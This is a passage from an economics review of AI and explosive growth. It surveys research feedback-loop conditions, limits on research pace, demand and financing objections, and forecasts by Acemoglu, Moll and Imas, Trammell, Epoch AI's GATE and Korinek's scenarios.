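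As a simplified example with made-up ratios, suppose λ/β is 0.6 in software and 0.5 in chip design, and the same virtual researchers do all the work in both. Increasing the number of researchers by 1 percent eventually improves software by 0.6 percent and chips by 0.5 percent. Together, these improvements increase the number of researchers by 1.1 percent, which is more than the original increase, so the loop sustains itself, although it would not with improvements in only one of the two sectors.

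Partial automation can also contribute to a singularity. If machines contribute only 5 percent of the input to chip research but λ/β there is 5, the sector adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the strength of the loop. Software would then need a ratio above 0.75 to push the total above 1.

Davidson and colleagues run a simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The simulation produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks such as Jones's "weak links" don't overturn this result if AI automates further tasks fast enough.

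The condition is more informative than the six years. It identifies the quantities that matter and explains how estimates as low as 1/3 for the whole economy can be consistent with an explosion that starts in AI. The six-year figure depends on trends from a period when people did most of the research, helped by fast-growing computing budgets, and those trends may not hold when machines do the research. It also depends on AI being able to do all of software research, which is much of what is in dispute.

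Forethought, the research group that published Eth and Davidson's review, has put rough odds on each loop. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating AI progress. The figure is about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are qualitative judgements about AI progress rather than GDP.

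### Limits on the pace of research

In all of these calculations, more research effort brings faster progress. The 2025 revision also considers models in which technology's growth rate has a ceiling. If some experiments have to follow one another, adding researchers helps less and less, and the growth rate approaches that ceiling. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many scientists work on it. In these models, automating research would bring the growth rate closer to the ceiling but not beyond it.

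Technology has advanced steadily while the number of researchers has grown, which is consistent with two explanations. Ideas may be getting harder to find while extra researchers make up for it (β and λ both well above zero), or ideas may be no harder to find and extra researchers may contribute almost nothing (both close to zero). Bloom and colleagues estimate only the ratio of the two parameters, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

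Trammell and Korinek reply that the ceiling may not be fixed. Machines may be better than people at working in parallel, and better technology may speed up the experiments themselves, for instance by replacing some with simulations. They concede that we can only speculate about whether this would raise the ceiling fast enough for an explosion. Even with a ceiling, growth would not stay constant if machines also took over production, because steady technological progress would then be enough for a Type I explosion.

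Research may also depend on information that only real-world activity generates. Language models improved quickly in part because developers could draw on the text of the internet, which took decades to build up. Further progress may require records of what people learn on the job, which accumulate with the growth of the economy rather than the number of chips. If so, a self-contained explosion in software is much less likely, because the scarce input to research would grow only in line with output, and a high λ/β in software would no longer be enough to produce one. This objection seems stronger in fields such as medicine and manufacturing than in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many results by itself.

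### Who would pay for the research?

Even if a growth explosion is technically possible, firms may have no reason to finance it. In many growth models, an innovator earns profits only until a competitor develops something better. The faster innovations arrive, the shorter this period becomes, and in an explosion it would shrink to nothing. Investment in research therefore falls before growth can explode. Many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research, for simplicity, and still produce constant growth.

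Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which AI slows growth. Innovation in their model takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them. This shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other, so firms invest less and growth falls on balance. The argument works well for research that firms finance from temporary monopolies, but less well where governments pay for research or a firm uses its discoveries itself and keeps them secret.

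A newer objection is that consumer demand may be too weak to sustain AI innovation. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper published in October, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that transformative automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. That would shrink the consumer market, and AI innovation could lose the returns that fund it. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes how growth could then stop. Firms that expect a smaller market for what AI produces may find it unprofitable to automate the next task, so productivity stalls even though the technology could go further. The simulation behind this scenario has two types of household, one of which spends more of any extra income than the other.

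In the BIS scenario, shifting income towards savers slows growth, the reverse of the usual result, because the return on innovation depends on consumer sales. The disagreement is about whether firms would keep building machines mainly to build more machines, with consumption postponed. The effect also depends on whether the consumer market shrinks in absolute terms or only as a share of output. If output rises tenfold while consumption falls from 80 to 20 percent of it, consumption still grows to two and a half times its original level.

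Other work suggests that weak demand would slow growth rather than stop it. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. In their model, the central bank can turn the slump into a boom with expansionary policy, though not easily. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, examines several models and concludes that output would shrink only under unrealistic assumptions. Under milder assumptions, lost demand could still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

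## How have economists and forecasters responded?

The economists who argue against an early growth explosion mostly accept the theory that Trammell and Korinek survey. They doubt that machines will soon do enough of the work to cause one, and expect small gains until then. Trammell has since raised a separate objection, that measured GDP might not explode even if machines did all the work.

### Responses to the survey itself

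Three publications discuss or cite the survey without disputing it. *AI could trigger explosive growth*, a report in the trade publication Central Banking, summarised the survey's results and added that the economist Daron Acemoglu had recently given a similar warning. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites it in passing, including for the conditions under which automation changes the growth regime and the labour share. Korinek and colleagues call it a comprehensive framework and build on it, but Korinek also co-wrote the survey.

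Trammell has been more critical of the models. In an interview with Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, he said that work on explosive growth relies too heavily on Jones's research equation, in which progress speeds up without limit as researchers are added. He gave the example of engineers sent to improve an assembly line, who can achieve only so much in five minutes, however many arrive. But he thinks the equation could also be too pessimistic if large AI systems avoid the communication delays between human researchers. Trammell also finds models that divide work into tasks less useful than he once did, though he still values them for qualitative insight.

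### Small gains over the next decade

Acemoglu's estimate is the best-known case for a small effect. In an April 2024 draft, he predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.71 percent in total over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warns readers not to mistake this for 0.71 points a year, which the blogger would have found plausible.

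Acemoglu estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. In round numbers, if AI affects 5 percent of the economy's work and makes it 14 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.7 percent. He lowers the estimate to less than 0.55 percent because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while some later gains must come from work that depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success. In the published version, he predicts that GDP will rise by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

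Trammell and Korinek object in the 2025 revision that analyses like this one concentrate on production and neglect research. The estimate also relies on evidence about AI from 2024 and earlier. Acemoglu acknowledges that both points matter a great deal. MIT Sloan reports that he writes that the result would change considerably only if AI affected a larger fraction of tasks or could make new discoveries. The survey's models vary both of these factors. The estimate is therefore a forecast for limited AI, and it doesn't contradict a model of what happens when machines can do everything.

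In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view despite being very optimistic about AI's capabilities. They agree that nothing in growth theory limits growth to single digits, and they even produce a short-term growth explosion in a textbook model.

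They recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must then average about 6 percent a year for the economy to double by the fifteenth. This is a useful check on casual predictions, but people judge which incomes are plausible from their experience of 2 percent growth, so the exercise favours predictions that growth will stay near that rate.

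The main argument is that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

The first two are the most serious obstacles. The second covers messy jobs, services that people want from other people, and scarce physical inputs, and it overlaps with Jones's "weak links." The fifth looks unnecessary in the long run, because in the 2025 revision fully automated production can accelerate growth even if technology advances at a steady pace. It matters more within 15 years, because machines have less time to accumulate.

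Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They are more likely to win that bet than to be right about 10 percent, and winning would be little evidence about later decades. They explicitly make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and Trammell and Korinek give no date for full automation, so both pairs could be right. Even the baseline of 4 to 5 percent would be more than double the average US rate over the past 150 years.

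In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue that AI will transform the economy slowly, over decades, as people and institutions adapt to it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, grants that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could hold growth back for two or three decades, but he doubts that such barriers would last, because some jurisdiction would eventually let robots do every job they do better than people. This is a good reply about the long run, but Trammell concedes most of what Narayanan and Kapoor argue about the near future.

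People who work on AI tend to forecast much higher growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The economist Tom Cunningham has charted such forecasts in two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) raises the possibility that the two groups differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they start from.

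### Would economic data give any warning?

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity. If machines were becoming gross substitutes for workers, capital's share of income and the growth rate should both rise as machines accumulate. Information technology should also make up a rapidly growing share of the capital stock.

Trammell and Korinek report the results in the 2025 revision. Capital and labour were still gross complements, growth was not rising, and information technology's share of capital was not rising sharply. Capital's share of income had risen modestly at most, for reasons mostly unrelated to automation. A footnote adds that one of the two authors has extended the analysis to 2025 in unpublished work and reached the same conclusions.

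The same footnote mentions a further test, which Trammell explained to Epoch AI. A factory may employ few people but buy parts that many people made, so he used American input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, to calculate capital's share along the entire supply chain. If this share reached one, production could continue without any human work. The share has stayed flat for almost all goods. For semiconductors, it has been about one half for as long as the data go back, although the detailed figures come out only every five years. Trammell noted that the test covers only the United States, and that countries with more automation, such as Japan, might show a change earlier.

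Trammell and Korinek say in the 2025 revision that these results can't rule out an imminent transformation, because an explosion that begins in research would give "minimal advance warning" in conventional economic indicators. This is plausible for GDP. Suppose automated AI research accounts for 0.1 percent of GDP and its output doubles every year. At constant prices, it adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. It wouldn't stand out clearly from ordinary fluctuations until the fifth year, when it adds 1.6 points.

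The claim is weaker for data on AI research itself, where an explosion of this kind should show up first. The 2025 revision cites work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that capital's share of AI research was growing substantially and at an accelerating rate. That fits the early stages of a research-led explosion, but it would also fit an industry that simply needs a lot of computing power. If economy-wide statistics would look normal with or without an approaching explosion, they aren't evidence for or against one.

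Nordhaus's tests are more informative about an explosion led by production, because that would require many new machines, which statisticians would count. Even then, there could be little warning. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all of the divergence by 2030 comes after 2027. They note that AI's muted effects on employment so far are consistent with both a small impact and the very beginning of a large one.

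### Why measured GDP might not explode

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. Models with only one good, like most of those in the survey, can't show what happens when spending shifts from one good to another. Trammell considers an economy that at first produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so they gradually spend more of their income on music. When quartets account for nine tenths of spending, GDP growth is

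0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%

Growth continues to fall towards 1 percent, although people have music as well as all the food they would have had anyway. Producing food faster doesn't solve the problem. If robots doubled the food supply every year but people spent only 1 percent of their income on food, GDP would still grow by only about 2 percent.

This resembles the weak-link argument, but it doesn't require any task that only people can do, so it holds even if robots can play the quartets. It requires only that the supply of newer goods grow more slowly than the supply of older ones. Trammell gives two reasons to expect this. Inventing more kinds of goods spreads researchers more thinly across them, and producers learn more slowly while they are still making small quantities. Spending then shifts toward the newer goods, as it has with books. Anyone can get unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury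 Tales*, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The argument shows that full automation doesn't guarantee explosive GDP growth, but it doesn't show that GDP growth will stay low. Robots that could do everything might also speed up production of the new goods, and people might keep wanting more of the old ones. Trammell still calls the case for explosive growth powerful. His central estimate for a fully automated economy, with an enormous range around it, is growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's. He bases this on octopuses, intelligent animals that can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

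Trammell estimates a 1/2 chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. He sees a 1/3 chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently holds growth below that level. If none does, he sees a 1/4 chance that growth peaks below it anyway, so the total is 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

Even the cautious half of Trammell's estimate could include growth far above normal. A widely used threshold for explosive growth, from a report by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. At that pace, world output would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Growth of 20 percent would fall on the cautious side of Trammell's estimate but would still be unprecedented in the leading economies.

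Trammell's point also affects how to judge the other forecasts. Moll and Imas could win their bet even if AI had transformed the world, if people spent most of their money on new goods whose supply grew slowly. Trammell suggests tracking energy use, or a measure of welfare that combines interest rates with the value people place on reducing their risk of death. He tentatively accepts that GDP may not be a bad guide to how fast the world seems to be changing.

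### Forecasts from the same models

For probabilities, the 2023 edition refers readers to a review by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023). They give three reasons why AI could make growth about ten times faster. AI workers can multiply as the economy grows, which restores the old feedback loop between population and ideas. The number of AI workers could also increase quickly, and rapid automation could concentrate a large gain in output into a short period. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none is decisive. They put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even.

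Epoch AI later built GATE, a simulation that combines AI development with a model of the economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes the modellers' surprise at how early growth takes off in the simulation. With default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them.

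This seems to conflict with Jones, who argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones suggests how both could be right. With plentiful machines and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half, automating 30 percent of today's human tasks multiplies output by 1/0.7², or about two. That adds less than 2 percent a year if the automation takes 40 years, but almost 20 percent a year if it takes four. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the speed of automation. Growth would slow again if automation stopped at 30 percent.

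*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, focuses on automated AI research. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek cite it alongside GATE as work that predicts near-complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid growth. They note that both have speculative elements.

They also make their own rough calculation. If AI systems need about 10,000 times as much data as a person to learn a comparable skill, and that requirement halves every year, the gap closes in about 13 years. They give a range of one to two decades. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that today's systems fall short of full automation mainly because they learn less efficiently than people.

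In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues translated assumptions about AI into three economic scenarios, without attaching probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute published the paper. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI, but the authors say the views are their own.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Comparable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | Acemoglu |
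| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | Banks and consultancies in 2023 |
| Extreme | 32 percent higher | GATE, *AI 2027* |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. The labour share falls from 60 percent to 45 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, but other wages are 34 percent higher, because AI does not yet do physical work and demand for physical work rises. The median answers of 10,980 American adults surveyed for the same study imply something close to the substantial scenario.

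Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. This is weak evidence for their view, because the scenarios were chosen to span the range of published predictions.

In this model, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030 in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. The authors say this is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback that produces a singularity in Korinek's work with Davidson. The 15 percent growth rate comes almost entirely from automating cognitive work in production. The model stops in 2030, too early to show whether this is the start of a new growth regime or a burst that fades once AI has taken over that work.
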